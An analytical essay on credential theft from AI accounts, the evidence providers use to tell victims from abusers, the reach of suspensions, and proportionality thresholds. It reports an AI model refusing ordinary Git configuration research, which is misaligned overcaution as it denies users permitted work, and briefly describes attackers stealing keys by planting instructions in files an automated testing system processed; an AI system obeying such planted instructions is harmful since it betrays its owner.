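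In one case, Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. They stole AI keys from their targets during several break-ins and used one of those keys against other organisations for about three weeks, so the record of a legitimate account showed serious crimes. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also kept developing an online shop for stolen payment card records.

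The thieves stole these keys through the targets' software suppliers. An owner whose key is stolen this way may have been negligent only in choosing the supplier, or not at all.

A Russian-speaking group obtained an AI company's keys by planting instructions in material that the company's automated testing system processed. The group then switched to the stolen keys for its attacks, including its continuing attempts to break into the same company. Anyone reading the account's requests would have seen it being used to attack its own owner. That is fairly good evidence of theft, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also hire people to test their defences.

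The hacktivist who used stolen keys to run attacks for a month was harder to notice, because the attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

Anthropic says the attackers stole the keys from customers and did not compromise its own systems. It also says it banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates and worked with governments, industry partners and victims to deal with the threat. But "victims" could mean the organisations the thieves attacked, the customers whose keys they used, or both.

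Anthropic's account of these cases does not say whether it suspended the owners of the keys, when it told them, or who paid for the usage. The only hint of how it treated them is a remark that malware kept collecting new logins because a victim's key or account "may be identified as compromised and reset". Anthropic also does not explain the three weeks. Perhaps nobody noticed, or its investigators were watching the attackers to learn more about them. An owner would have good reason to ask which, because the record against them was growing the whole time.

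### Four kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

Providers rarely see a theft happen. They have to infer it from how the account behaves and what its owner says.

**A break with past usage** is the most obvious sign that an account has been hijacked. In *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026), an independent developer admitted leaving a Gemini key exposed on a public web page for a few hours. Spending then rose from at most $5 a day to about $1,924 overnight, all of it on the most expensive model. The developer argued that this could only be theft, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a small project's spending to grow almost 400-fold in a night. The choice of model can be even stronger evidence than the amount spent. In *Gemini Web sdk and project suspended* (2026), the owner of another project found calls to models that nothing in the project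 used. A successful launch would normally bring more calls to the models already in use.

A sudden jump in spending is stronger evidence against ordinary growth than against a dishonest owner. A fraudster can use an account normally for a few weeks and then start abusing it, which would produce much the same spending chart as a hijacking. New customers have no past usage to compare with. Thieves can also avoid a jump by mixing stolen use with legitimate use, as the hacktivist did.

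Google also seems to have flagged legitimate use as hijacking, if its customers are right. In *Google Cloud Project Suspended For "Hijacked Instance"* (traffic108, 2026), the owner of a currency-trading system said it needed to run heavily and continuously. In *URGENT*, Tanveer116004 (2026) called a suspension for "hijacked resources" a false positive and pointed to a bill of $0. A $0 bill doesn't rule out hijacking, because a thief may use a project for something that costs nothing, such as sending phishing messages.

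Requests from a country or network that the customer has never used are a sign of theft. But customers travel, use VPNs, move their software to another hosting company and hire contractors abroad. A thief can also rent a connection that looks like an ordinary household's.

Like location, the software a customer uses can mislead a provider. Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to sites running new-api, an open-source program that many transfer stations use to manage their keys. But anyone can install new-api or a similar program, and a developer might do so just to reach several AI services through one address. A provider that treats such a gateway as a sign of theft will wrongly suspect some of those developers.

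**Suspicious traffic confined to one credential** is good evidence of a hijacked account when the customer is a large company. If a customer has 20 keys and only one has begun to carry suspicious traffic, that key has probably leaked. The provider can also disable that key instead of suspending the whole account. But an employee who misuses the company's access will probably use one key as well, so the pattern doesn't distinguish a thief from a dishonest employee. Many small customers have only one key, which carries all their traffic whether or not it has been stolen.

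The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the thieves in Google's cases most often got in with cloud credentials, which can give access to far more than one AI service. Unit 42 found that thieves who control a developer's account can create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off alerts. To the provider, the victim then looks like a customer preparing to abuse the service.

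**The owner's reply** comes last, usually after the provider has acted. Google Cloud tells suspended customers to explain in their appeal what caused the problem, how they fixed it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone compromised the project. An honest victim may find these sensible questions harder to answer than a fraudster does, because the victim has to find the actual leak, sometimes without access to the logs, while the fraudster can make one up. In *GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* (2026), a customer said that every attempt to open the key management pages led back to the suspension notice, so they could not tell which key the thief was using or delete it.

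Honest owners can also be wrong about what happened. Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in Britain, saw his Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% of his limit while he was deliberately not using it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic told him that someone had used a compromised session to create unauthorised access tokens. De Swardt denied that he had been compromised. A provider that expected every real victim to acknowledge the compromise would have misjudged him.

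### Why a plea of theft proves little

Almost every suspended customer has a reason to say that someone stole their credentials, whether or not it is true. Suppose a provider suspends 100 accounts after a sudden jump in use, 80 of them belonging to victims and 20 to abusers. If 72 of the victims and 19 of the abusers say their credentials were stolen, 79% of the people making that claim are victims, compared with 80% of everyone suspended. The claim therefore barely helps the provider tell victims from abusers.

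Evidence is more useful if an abuser would have trouble producing it. Suppose a provider has suspended 80 victims and 20 abusers, and investigators find the logins of 32 victims and, by coincidence, one abuser in a batch stolen by malware. Of the 33 customers with this evidence, 32 (97%) are victims. But the other 48 victims, 60% of the total, would stay suspended if the provider restored only customers who had it.

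These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, and a better test only partly solves it. A provider can set a test to keep out nearly all the abusers or to let in nearly all the victims, but it is unlikely to do both.

Some other evidence is also hard to fake. If a provider sees the same attacker on hundreds of unrelated accounts, the owners are probably not all involved. An owner who reports the problem before the provider notices is more believable than one who first mentions it in an appeal. OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API credit purchase charges* recommends that customers who see suspicious activity report it through an OpenAI form.

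A determined cheat could get round even these checks by selling a login to a reseller, letting the buyers use it and then reporting it stolen. The traffic would be the same as on a real victim's account, including the new locations and the attacker. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to know that the reseller had paid the customer, which it can't see.

Repeated claims of theft are suspicious, but less so than they seem, because an honest customer may be hijacked twice in a month. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* notes that as long as malware remains on a customer's computer, the next login gives the thief a new session to steal.

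### How Anthropic treated users with stolen sessions

In late August 2026, Anthropic began emailing Claude users whose login sessions had been stolen by malware. A session keeps someone signed in between visits, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor a login code sent to the user's phone. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this was general-purpose malware that collects whatever passwords and logins it finds, and typically arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app.

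Anthropic signed the users out, which made the stolen sessions useless, and refunded the unauthorised charges. It also removed their saved payment cards, because a thief could have used them to buy extra usage. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes the email to users, in which Anthropic apologised for the disruption and explained what they might have noticed, such as usage limits that refilled and then drained while they weren't using Claude. Anthropic advised them to remove the malware before logging in again, then secure their email accounts and add their cards back.

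Nobody had to appeal, although the headline of Zorz's article and some of the users called this a lockout or a suspension. Users could sign in again as soon as they had dealt with the malware. Anthropic told them that it had no reason to think the malware was related to anything they had done with Claude. It didn't hold the infection against them, even though one user traced theirs to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum.

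This response works well partly because a mistake does little harm. A user whom Anthropic signed out by mistake would lose a few minutes and have to enter a card number again. Anthropic therefore did not need to be very sure that someone was a victim before acting, and could stop the theft without first deciding who was telling the truth.

Paubox (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thief took over or what the thief did with them. According to the email, someone was consuming users' paid capacity. If a thief had used one of the sessions to write malware, Anthropic might have banned the account before investigating, and nothing it has published about these thefts rules that out. De Swardt also received only a partial refund of £44.49, about $60, on a $200 subscription.

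### The Gemini customer and the "hijacked resources" notice

In *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a customer said Google had suspended their project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacked resources". The customer said they had billing enabled, used Gemini for personal development and testing through a gateway they ran themselves, and had not intentionally abused the service.

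The notice gave no technical details, so the customer did not know whether the cause was the gateway, the number of simultaneous requests, the use of rented servers or something else. They asked whether gateways like NewAPI and OneAPI broke Google's rules. Unit 42 found that many transfer stations run on these programs. Meanwhile the customer had started replacing keys, tightening limits and reading the logs.

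At least three explanations fit the post. A thief may have been using one of the keys, as another forum member suspected. Google's systems may have wrongly flagged the gateway as a transfer station. Or the customer may have been letting other people use the gateway, which they would have little reason to mention. Only the customer's side is public, and it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

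The notice's wording is odd. If somebody hijacked the project, its owner is the victim, yet the suspension fell on the owner. The phrase may be standard, since several other customers quote it or something close to it. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, the operators of a live service said Google had not warned them or told them which credential was involved. In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, ErikaB (2026), a Google community manager, wrote in May that such posts had become more common and often involved suspected key misuse or account hijacking.

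In one of these cases, the developer of an app called Kinta blames Google for the opening that the thief used. The developer wrote in *[CRITICAL OUTAGE] Project kinta-app-1dfa4 Suspended Over Gemini Exploitation (Production Down)* that an old key, visible to users in the app, had silently gained access to Gemini through the platform's default settings. If so, the key was harmless when the developer published it, and it is hard to call that negligence. Google's own guidance describes some keys as "supposed to be public".

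It would be unfair to conclude from this comparison that Anthropic treats hijacked customers well and Google treats them badly, because the evidence comes from opposite sides. Most of what is known about the Claude thefts comes from Anthropic's own email, while the Google cases come from customers who were angry or desperate enough to post. Some suspended Google customers get their projects back. Larry, in *Issue*, reported solving the problem after fixing several faults with API keys, but the owner in the Gemini Web case said that support had refused to reinstate the project.

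A thief who hijacks a Claude subscription mostly gets access to Claude, the owner's conversations and any connected tools. A Google Cloud project can contain servers, databases and credentials for other systems, and a thief who gets inside may leave other ways back in. Google therefore has a better reason to shut everything down until someone has checked it. But the shutdown also harms the owner more, because running services stop and users lose access to the project, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*.

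That justifies acting fast and broadly, but not telling customers so little. Anthropic could tell its users what the thief had taken and what to do about it without revealing how it had spotted the theft. If Google had named the key that carried the suspicious traffic, the Gemini customer could have checked whether their own software was using it. An honest owner would have known within minutes whether to look for a thief or argue that Google had made a mistake.

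## The reach of a suspension: whole organisations and their customers

Google stopped everything in the Gemini customer's project, whatever triggered the suspension. The reach of a suspension is all the people and services that lose access because of one enforcement action. It depends partly on what the provider switches off and partly on what other people have built on top of it, which the provider often knows little about. If two customers leak the same kind of key, one might lose a test script while the other's shop goes offline.

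### What a provider can switch off

The narrowest measure is to disable a single API key, which stops the software that uses it but leaves the customer's other keys working. Banning a user takes away that person's conversations and tools. Suspending an organisation does the same to every member at once, and its API keys may also stop working.

People who lose access can't always tell whether the provider has suspended their own account or their whole organisation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* now distinguishes a banned user from an organisation "on hold". When a member whose own account is in good standing logs in, they see which of their organisations Anthropic has paused and can ask for a review.

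Google has more levels because it sells AI through accounts that may also hold servers, databases and email. The table combines its levels with the simpler ones.

| The provider acts against | What stops | Who else may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | Software that uses the key | End users of that software |
| One member of an organisation | That person's access | Usually nobody |
| A whole organisation | Every member's access, and sometimes the keys | Colleagues, and end users of the company's products |
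| A cloud project | Everything running in the project, AI or not | End users of every service in it |
| A cloud billing account | Every project that the account pays for | Users of projects that had no part in the problem |
| A person's whole Google account | Gmail, Photos, Drive and Google Cloud | Users of any cloud project that the person alone owns |
| The account of a company that hosts others | The services of all its customers | Those customers and their end users |

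A problem with one person's login can take down a company's product. According to Google Cloud, when Google suspends a project's only owner, it suspends the project too. A second active owner prevents this, so Google recommends having more than one. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored data much sooner.

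*Appeal* (Lv, 2026) is by the independent developer whose exposed Gemini key was used to run up a large bill overnight. When Google suspended the project, it also switched off the maps in Lv's software and the service that let people sign in with their Google accounts. Lv wrote that neither had anything to do with the theft and that getting them back was more urgent than the refund. Stopping those services protected nobody unless the stolen key also gave access to them.

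### Two companies in April 2026

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology company based in Argentina. Pato Molina, its chief technology officer, posted the notice on X. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes it at length. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected a high volume of signals that broke its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings". It did not name the rule, and Molina said he had no idea which one it was.

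Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours. Molina then wrote, "Apparently, it was a false positive," according to NDTV. Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026) attributes the finding to Anthropic. Most likely, Anthropic told Molina, and he repeated it publicly.

If the notice and Molina are both right, somebody at Anthropic looked at the evidence against a legitimate company and confirmed it. This is worrying because human review is the usual remedy for a classifier's mistakes. But the notice doesn't show how much the reviewer saw. A person who reads only the flagged messages, without learning who the customer is or what the other 60 people were doing, may repeat the classifier's mistake.

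The reports describe the harm to Belo's staff, who lost a tool they used every day, along with its connections to their other software, their saved instructions and their past conversations. Molina advised other companies not to depend on one AI provider, but conceded that using a second is expensive because staff have to learn both and the integrations don't move easily between them. Tom's Hardware points out that losing access to Amazon's cloud, or to the service that handles its logins, could strand a company in the same way.

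The agricultural technology company had a similar experience on a Monday morning. alpinisme, the employee who described it, put the number of suspended users at about 70. Raw Signal's *A Reddit post claims Anthropic suspended an entire organization without warning* quotes a Reddit post that has nearly identical sentences but puts the number at about 110. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same company. One may count people and the other paid seats, or somebody may have corrected the figure. Anthropic has not confirmed either account.

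The company in alpinisme's story paid for a Team plan, which staff used to talk to Claude, and a separate API account, which its software used. The same people administered both. After Anthropic suspended the Team plan, the API keys kept working and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for them. But Anthropic had banned the administrators' email addresses, so none of them could log in to see what the company was using or what it owed.

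If alpinisme is right, the suspension was both too broad and too narrow. It stopped about 70 people, most or all of whom had presumably done nothing wrong, but a dangerous person at the company could carry on if they had an API key.

It also left the company exposed to the kind of theft described in the previous section. Customers whose accounts are hijacked often find out by checking their usage, but here the keys still worked while nobody at the company could check. A thief could have spent the company's money for days. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a provider that locks out an account's administrators should either disable the keys too or leave somebody able to monitor their use.

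### Railway: twenty minutes' suspension, eight hours' outage

Neither company could see how the decision to suspend it was made, and neither has published a detailed account of what failed and when. The best record of how a suspension's effects spread comes from cloud hosting. Railway builds developers' code, runs it on servers and connects it to the internet. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users, with about ten million services, databases and APIs between them.

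On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account, the one that ran its live service. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, tell the story from Railway's side. They describe an automated action that covered many Google Cloud accounts and caught theirs incorrectly. Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC, and by 22:19 the staff had found the cause. At 22:22 they filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager at Google. Google gave the account back at 22:29. (Khanduri and De Arkland also date the suspension itself to 22:20, ten minutes after the first alarm, so at least one of these times must be wrong.)

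The suspension therefore lasted at most about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours and spread to computers that Google did not own.

Railway had moved much of its customers' software onto its own hardware and ran some of the rest on Amazon's cloud. Those machines kept running after Google cut Railway off, but visitors reach them through Railway's edge proxies, which look up where each service is and pass the request along. The proxies got their directory from a system on Google Cloud, and each kept a temporary copy. At 22:35 those copies began to expire and the proxies could not fetch new ones. Visitors started getting "404" errors, which normally mean that a page doesn't exist, when they tried to reach programs that were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach anything that Railway hosted in any region.

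By 22:35 Google had lifted the suspension. This restored Railway's login but did not bring back the disks, machines and network that Google had stopped. Each needed a separate recovery, and customers' programs were of little use until all of them were working again.

| Stage of recovery | Time after Google restored the account |
|---|---|
| First disk available | 40 minutes |
| All disks available | 1 hour 25 minutes |
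| Machines begin to recover | 3 hours |
| Network carrying visitors' traffic again | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Customers can open Railway's dashboard | 4 hours 25 minutes |
| New software deployments being processed | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| Railway moves from repair to monitoring | 7 hours 45 minutes |

Some of the delay was a precaution by Railway, which held back new deployments so that the backlog would not overload the machines as they came up. GitHub caused some of the rest. Railway's systems had lost their stored data and were retrying a great many requests at once, so GitHub began limiting the traffic, presumably to protect itself from a suspicious burst. The limits stopped builds and blocked logins for some of the customers whom Google's suspension had already locked out.

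Customers could not simply move their data elsewhere. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that they could not reach their database backups while Railway's dashboard and API were down. One customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. The outage also lasted longer than the official figure for some customers. In *Incident Report*, a discussion thread opened by aarondf (2026), one customer reported being offline for more than 11 hours, until they redeployed their software by hand.

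### Did Google warn Railway?

Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand because it was acting across the whole platform. Railway gave the same account in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026), and Railway engineer Angelo Saraceno guessed that the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule.

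An unnamed source told TechRadar something different. The source said Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and had already warned the affected users about suspicious activity and possible lockouts.

These versions conflict less than they seem to. TechRadar doesn't report that Railway was among the users Google warned. Google may have warned some customers and suspended others without warning. It may also have written to an address at Railway that nobody checked, in which case both companies could believe they were telling the truth.

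Mining would explain why Railway looked suspicious, but that is a guess, and InfoQ found no public explanation from Google. Railway runs code for millions of strangers, and some of them may have been mining. Others may have been victims themselves, since Google Cloud tells customers that mining usually follows a compromise, such as a leaked credential. Google lifted the suspension seven minutes after the ticket, which is slight evidence against a serious case. However, Railway spends about $2 million a month, according to The Stack (2026), and a customer of that size would probably get a quick answer either way.

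Even that speed is in dispute. Saraceno told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage, whereas Railway's own timeline shows its Google account manager involved at 22:22. These may have been different people at Google, and a small customer wouldn't have an account manager.

Railway blamed Google for suspending its account but blamed itself for how far the effects spread. When it finished moving to its own hardware in March 2025, it left its API and database with Google because it judged the risk acceptable. It had also kept copies of its systems in several of Google's data centres. These protected against a fire or a broken machine but not against a suspension, because they all belonged to the same account. Railway has since said that it will keep Google only as a backup.

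A company that buys AI access faces the same problem. Even if it spreads its traffic over ten projects and fifty keys, one suspension of the organisation can stop all of them. Only a second provider would help, and that brings the costs Molina described.

### The wind farm dashboard

Google Cloud had a similar but smaller incident eight years earlier, in 2018, when it suspended a project that a company used to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* quotes the anonymous customer, whose teams watched the dashboard around the clock. They received an alert that the site was down, then a series of emails from Google about "potential suspicious activity". Google would delete the project if they didn't resolve the problem within three business days. The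 customer asked what would have happened if the person whose card paid for the account had been on leave.

The figures cover what the company was monitoring. It is unknown how many people noticed the gap in monitoring, and the turbines may well have kept turning. Still, a suspicion about payment had left power plant operators in eight countries unable to monitor their plants, which nobody would have guessed from a billing record.

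Google responded in 2018 by promising to end automatic fraud-based suspensions for established customers who paid offline, for instance by invoice. Established customers who paid online would get a delay, and a second person would review the other cases before Google acted. Google may not have broken this promise when it suspended Railway, because the promise concerned fraud and, if the reports of mining are right, the suspension was for abuse of Google's computers. Still, a customer like Railway might have expected the promise to protect it from an automated suspension.

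### One login for everything

Suspending a personal Google account can affect much of a person's life online because one login covers so many services. When Google mistakenly disabled Noah's account in November 2026, he lost access to Gmail, Photos, Drive, the coding app and any other company's website he signed in to with Google. Sharma notes that this was a secondary account, so Noah may have lost less than the developers who read his post feared losing themselves. They pointed out that a ban from Claude or OpenAI's Codex takes away a coding tool, while a ban from Google can also take away the email address you need to reset all your other passwords.

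A second complaint that weekend involved a different kind of link. Ed Andersen, a developer, said that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken at a convenience store with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his AdSense account, through which Google pays people for showing advertisements, and that suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that lets it earn money. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, although Elon Musk and others discussed the case as if he had. Because the channel depended on AdSense, which depended on the payments account, nobody needed to decide that the channel had done anything wrong.

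Google responded to fears that people could lose their email for using its AI. It said that when users break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. It wrote this into Antigravity's terms on 1 December. Sharma (2026) compares the old and new wording in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The old terms put the user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk, which worried readers who weren't sure what such an account included. Under the new terms, a suspension "will have no impact on your broader Google account" and the user can appeal to get access back.

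This is an improvement for people who break Antigravity's rules, because even those who do so knowingly now have a written promise that their email is safe. It would not have helped Noah, whom Google suspected of being a bot, because the new terms still allow a full suspension on that suspicion. For people it mistakes for bots, Google is relying on easier recovery. According to Faisal, on 1 December it began letting more people lift a suspension themselves by confirming a phone number.

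The difference is reasonable. Someone who runs Antigravity through a forbidden program has misused one service, and closing that service ends the problem. A thief who has taken over a Google login can read the owner's email and use it to get into their bank, so leaving Gmail open would leave the victim exposed. Google is right to close the whole account when it has good evidence of a takeover. This argument is weaker when Google suspects that an account is a spare kept by a bot, because there is no victim to protect.

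Suspending a personal account can also harm a company and its customers. For example, a founder might set up a company's cloud project with a personal Google account and never add a second owner. If Google then mistook the founder for a bot, its rule about sole owners would stop the company's product too, and customers would lose the service.

### Should a whole organisation answer for one member?

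The best argument for acting against groups is that abusers treat accounts as disposable. If a provider closes only the account it caught, the abuser moves to another, as proxy resellers do. When a fraudster sets up an organisation, its member accounts are all the fraudster's own, and closing them all harms nobody innocent unless the fraudster has been selling access to people who don't know where it comes from.

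A separate argument for suspending whole organisations applies to genuine companies, which know who their staff and users are and can train or remove them, while the provider sees only an email address or a key. Google Cloud tells customers whose main business is hosting other people's content to publish rules, take reports of abuse and act promptly on alerts. A company has a stronger reason to do this properly if it risks losing all its access rather than one key.

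The objection to suspending a whole organisation is that it punishes people for what their coworkers do. alpinisme wrote that any disgruntled employee or incompetent intern could get the whole business cut off. An angry employee would only need to type enough alarming requests before leaving, without doing any real harm.

The risk also grows with the size of the company. Suppose that each employee has a 0.1% chance a year of triggering a ban, whether by misconduct or by a classifier's mistake. If one person's ban closes the whole organisation's account, everyone's risk of losing access rises to about 6.8% a year in a company of 70 and about 86% in a company of 2,000. Large companies don't lose their AI tools that often, so either the real rate is far lower or providers already decline to treat large customers the way they appear to have treated Belo.

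Both arguments can be right, because providers meet both kinds of organisation. A provider has to judge which kind it is dealing with on partial evidence, and its mistakes affect the larger organisations. For example, it might find one abusive account in each of ten organisations. Nine are fraudulent, with 20 accounts each, and the tenth is an ordinary company where one of the 70 account holders broke the rules. If the provider closes all ten, it will have judged nine correctly, but 69 of the 250 accounts it closes (28%) will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

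A provider can justify closing a whole group of accounts with evidence that one person controls them all, and it can test whether that is so. Accounts that were opened in a single batch, share a card and send similar requests at the same hours are probably one operation. Sixty people at a registered company, with different jobs and different conversations, are probably separate users. If one of them breaks the rules, that is not evidence against the other 59. To close the whole company's accounts on that basis, the provider has to argue that the company should have prevented the misuse.

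That argument only works if the company had a chance to prevent the misuse. alpinisme's administrators heard nothing before the suspension and did not learn afterwards whose conduct had caused it. Staff wondered whether their questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites were the reason. The administrators could not remove the person responsible, if there was one, or warn the others, so the threat of a collective ban could not help them behave better.

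The case is weaker still for people further removed from the misuse. If some of Railway's users were mining cryptocurrency, Google could reasonably have expected Railway to find them. Railway's other customers could not police those users, and the visitors to their websites had probably never heard of Railway.

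## Proportionality: when to suspend at once, and what narrower measures can do

A provider usually has to act on misuse before it knows who is behind it. Waiting for a review may let an abuser do more damage, but suspending the account at once may cut off an innocent customer and everyone who relies on them.

### A threshold for acting before review

Let *p* be the probability that an abuser controls the account. Let *h* be the harm that the provider prevents by acting now instead of after a review, and *c* the harm to an innocent customer from losing access in the meantime. Immediate suspension prevents *h* with probability *p* and causes *c* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth it when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

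*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose a company would lose $50,000 if its product went offline during a review. If the provider suspects that someone is using the account to break into another firm, and the break-in would do $450,000 of damage before the review ended, it should suspend the account once *p* passes 10%. If it suspects only that someone is reselling access, which would do $5,000 of damage, it should wait unless *p* reaches 91%. The table adds a private subscriber, who has much less to lose. All amounts are invented.

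| Account | Suspected misuse | *c* | *h* | Suspend at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a live product | Break-in | $50,000 | $450,000 | 10% |
| Company with a live product | Resale | $50,000 | $5,000 | 91% |
| Private subscriber | Break-in | $200 | $450,000 | 0.04% |
| Private subscriber | Resale | $200 | $100 | 67% |

A provider that suspended accounts whenever it was at least 50% sure of misuse would get both of the company's cases wrong. If it were 30% sure of the break-in, it would wait, at an expected cost of $135,000, when suspension would have cost $35,000. If it were 60% sure of the resale, it would suspend the account, preventing $3,000 of harm on average but causing $20,000. No single threshold would get both cases right, because the break-in needs one of 30% or lower and the resale needs one above 60%.

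At the 0.04% threshold in the third row, the provider would cut off more than 2,000 innocent subscribers for every burglar it stopped. The harm and benefit are roughly equal in money terms, but few people would call the result fair. This suggests looking for a measure that does less harm to innocent subscribers than suspension before looking for a better threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

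A suspension can also harm the customer's end users. If they would lose another $100,000 between them, *c* becomes $150,000 and the threshold for the break-in rises from 10% to 25%. End users and the people the abuser is attacking also have a moral claim that the calculation leaves out, because neither group accepted the provider's terms.

The provider bears little of *c*. It may lose a subscription, whereas a serious attack carried out with its model could bring lawsuits and bad press. A provider that counted only a tenth of the company's loss would suspend it at a probability of 1.1% instead of 10%.

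The formula also assumes that a correct suspicion means a guilty customer, which is false for hijacked accounts. The owner of a hijacked account suffers *c* even when the provider is right. If every suspicious account were hijacked, suspension would be worthwhile only when *ph* exceeded *c*, so the threshold would be *c*/*h*, or 11% for the break-in. For the resale, suspension would never be worthwhile, because it would harm the owner more than the theft would.

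*h* is smaller when abusers can return on another account. If an abuser can move 80% of the planned damage to a spare account, suspending the first account prevents only $90,000 of the $450,000, and the threshold for immediate suspension rises from 10% to 36%. This weakens the case for suspending before a review, but not the case for a ban once a review has confirmed the abuse.

The provider can also overestimate *p*. If 1% of a service's accounts are abusive, one flag from the detector in the discussion of false positives makes *p* about 66%. If the provider treats a second flag as independent evidence, it will calculate *p* as 99.7% and suspend even a suspected reseller. But if both flags have the same cause, as with a reverse engineer whose requests all look alike, *p* is still about 66%.

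Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that a high score should never be enough on its own to close an account. In one example, a platform adds up automated flags, similarity to known malicious patterns, the model's confidence and the account's history, and disables the account when the total passes a threshold. Lavi proves that no such sum can guarantee that a particular requirement, such as having enough context, is met, because high marks elsewhere can make up for failing it. The proof is simple, but the result is useful because a compromised device or a coincidence could produce all four signals.

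When a requirement isn't met, Lavi would have the platform defer the decision, pass it to someone else or ask for information. That could be disastrous during a break-in. It seems more sensible to let missing context rule out a full suspension but not a narrower measure.

### How a narrower measure changes the threshold

Suppose the provider can also block a single API key, which would prevent 90% of the harm from the break-in and cost an innocent customer 5% as much as a full suspension. By the same formula, blocking the key is better than waiting if *p* exceeds 0.6%. Suspending the whole account as well would prevent only another $45,000 of harm and cost an innocent customer another $47,500, so it is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 51%.

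The threshold for a full suspension has risen from 10% to 51%, although the evidence about the account has not changed. For the suspected resale, the thresholds are 36% for blocking the key and 99% for a full suspension. Real measures may stop much less than 90% of the harm, and each one helps some innocent customers more than others.

### Keys, quotas and sessions

Revoking only the misused key lets hijacked customers and innocent colleagues keep running software that uses other keys. Google Cloud advises customers who have exposed an API key to generate a new one and check that they haven't published it anywhere else. If the exposed credential belongs to a service account, which software uses to act inside a cloud project, Google advises replacing every credential in the affected projects, because the thief may have reached anything the service account could open. Anthropic found attackers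 creating new keys in victims' accounts to keep their access after the clean-up. A dishonest account owner can also make another key after one is revoked.

Revocation can also be slow. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that a deleted Google key could keep working for up to 23 minutes, according to Rankiteo's *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time*, which summarises a press report. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, 23 minutes would cost the victim nearly $50,000. Newer kinds of Google credential stop working within seconds, so the delay may persist because Google has not made fixing it a priority.

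Cutting a customer's quota limits the charges if the account was hijacked, and keeps the service partly running if the customer was flagged by mistake. It works best against resale and distillation, which need high volume, although a reseller can spread the traffic over thousands of accounts. It does little against someone who wants one piece of malware. It also hurts honest customers who need the volume, like the currency trader whose system had to run continuously.

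Signing out every session takes a few minutes of an innocent customer's time, as with the stolen Claude logins. It helps only against thieves, since an abuser who owns the account can sign back in, and only until malware on the owner's computer steals the next session. *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google recommends tying each session to a single device, which reduces what a thief can do with a copied session.

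### Blocking a model, or offering a weaker one

A provider can also leave the account open and block only the model it is concerned about. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes this for its most cyber-capable models. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the customer may temporarily lose access to those models while OpenAI reviews the activity, and can contact support to get access back before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

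Customers who send safety identifiers fare better here too, because OpenAI may block only the end user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may block the whole organisation, and it doesn't mention review or warnings in that case. If that is how it works in practice, the measure that affects more innocent people gets less checking. Identifiers are easy to abuse because the customer supplies them, so a fraudulent customer can invent a new end user for every request.

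Blocking individual requests is narrower still. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from risky work that may be legitimate. Nobody loses an account over one blocked request, but repeated blocks become a nuisance. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude refused in April 2026 to help look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

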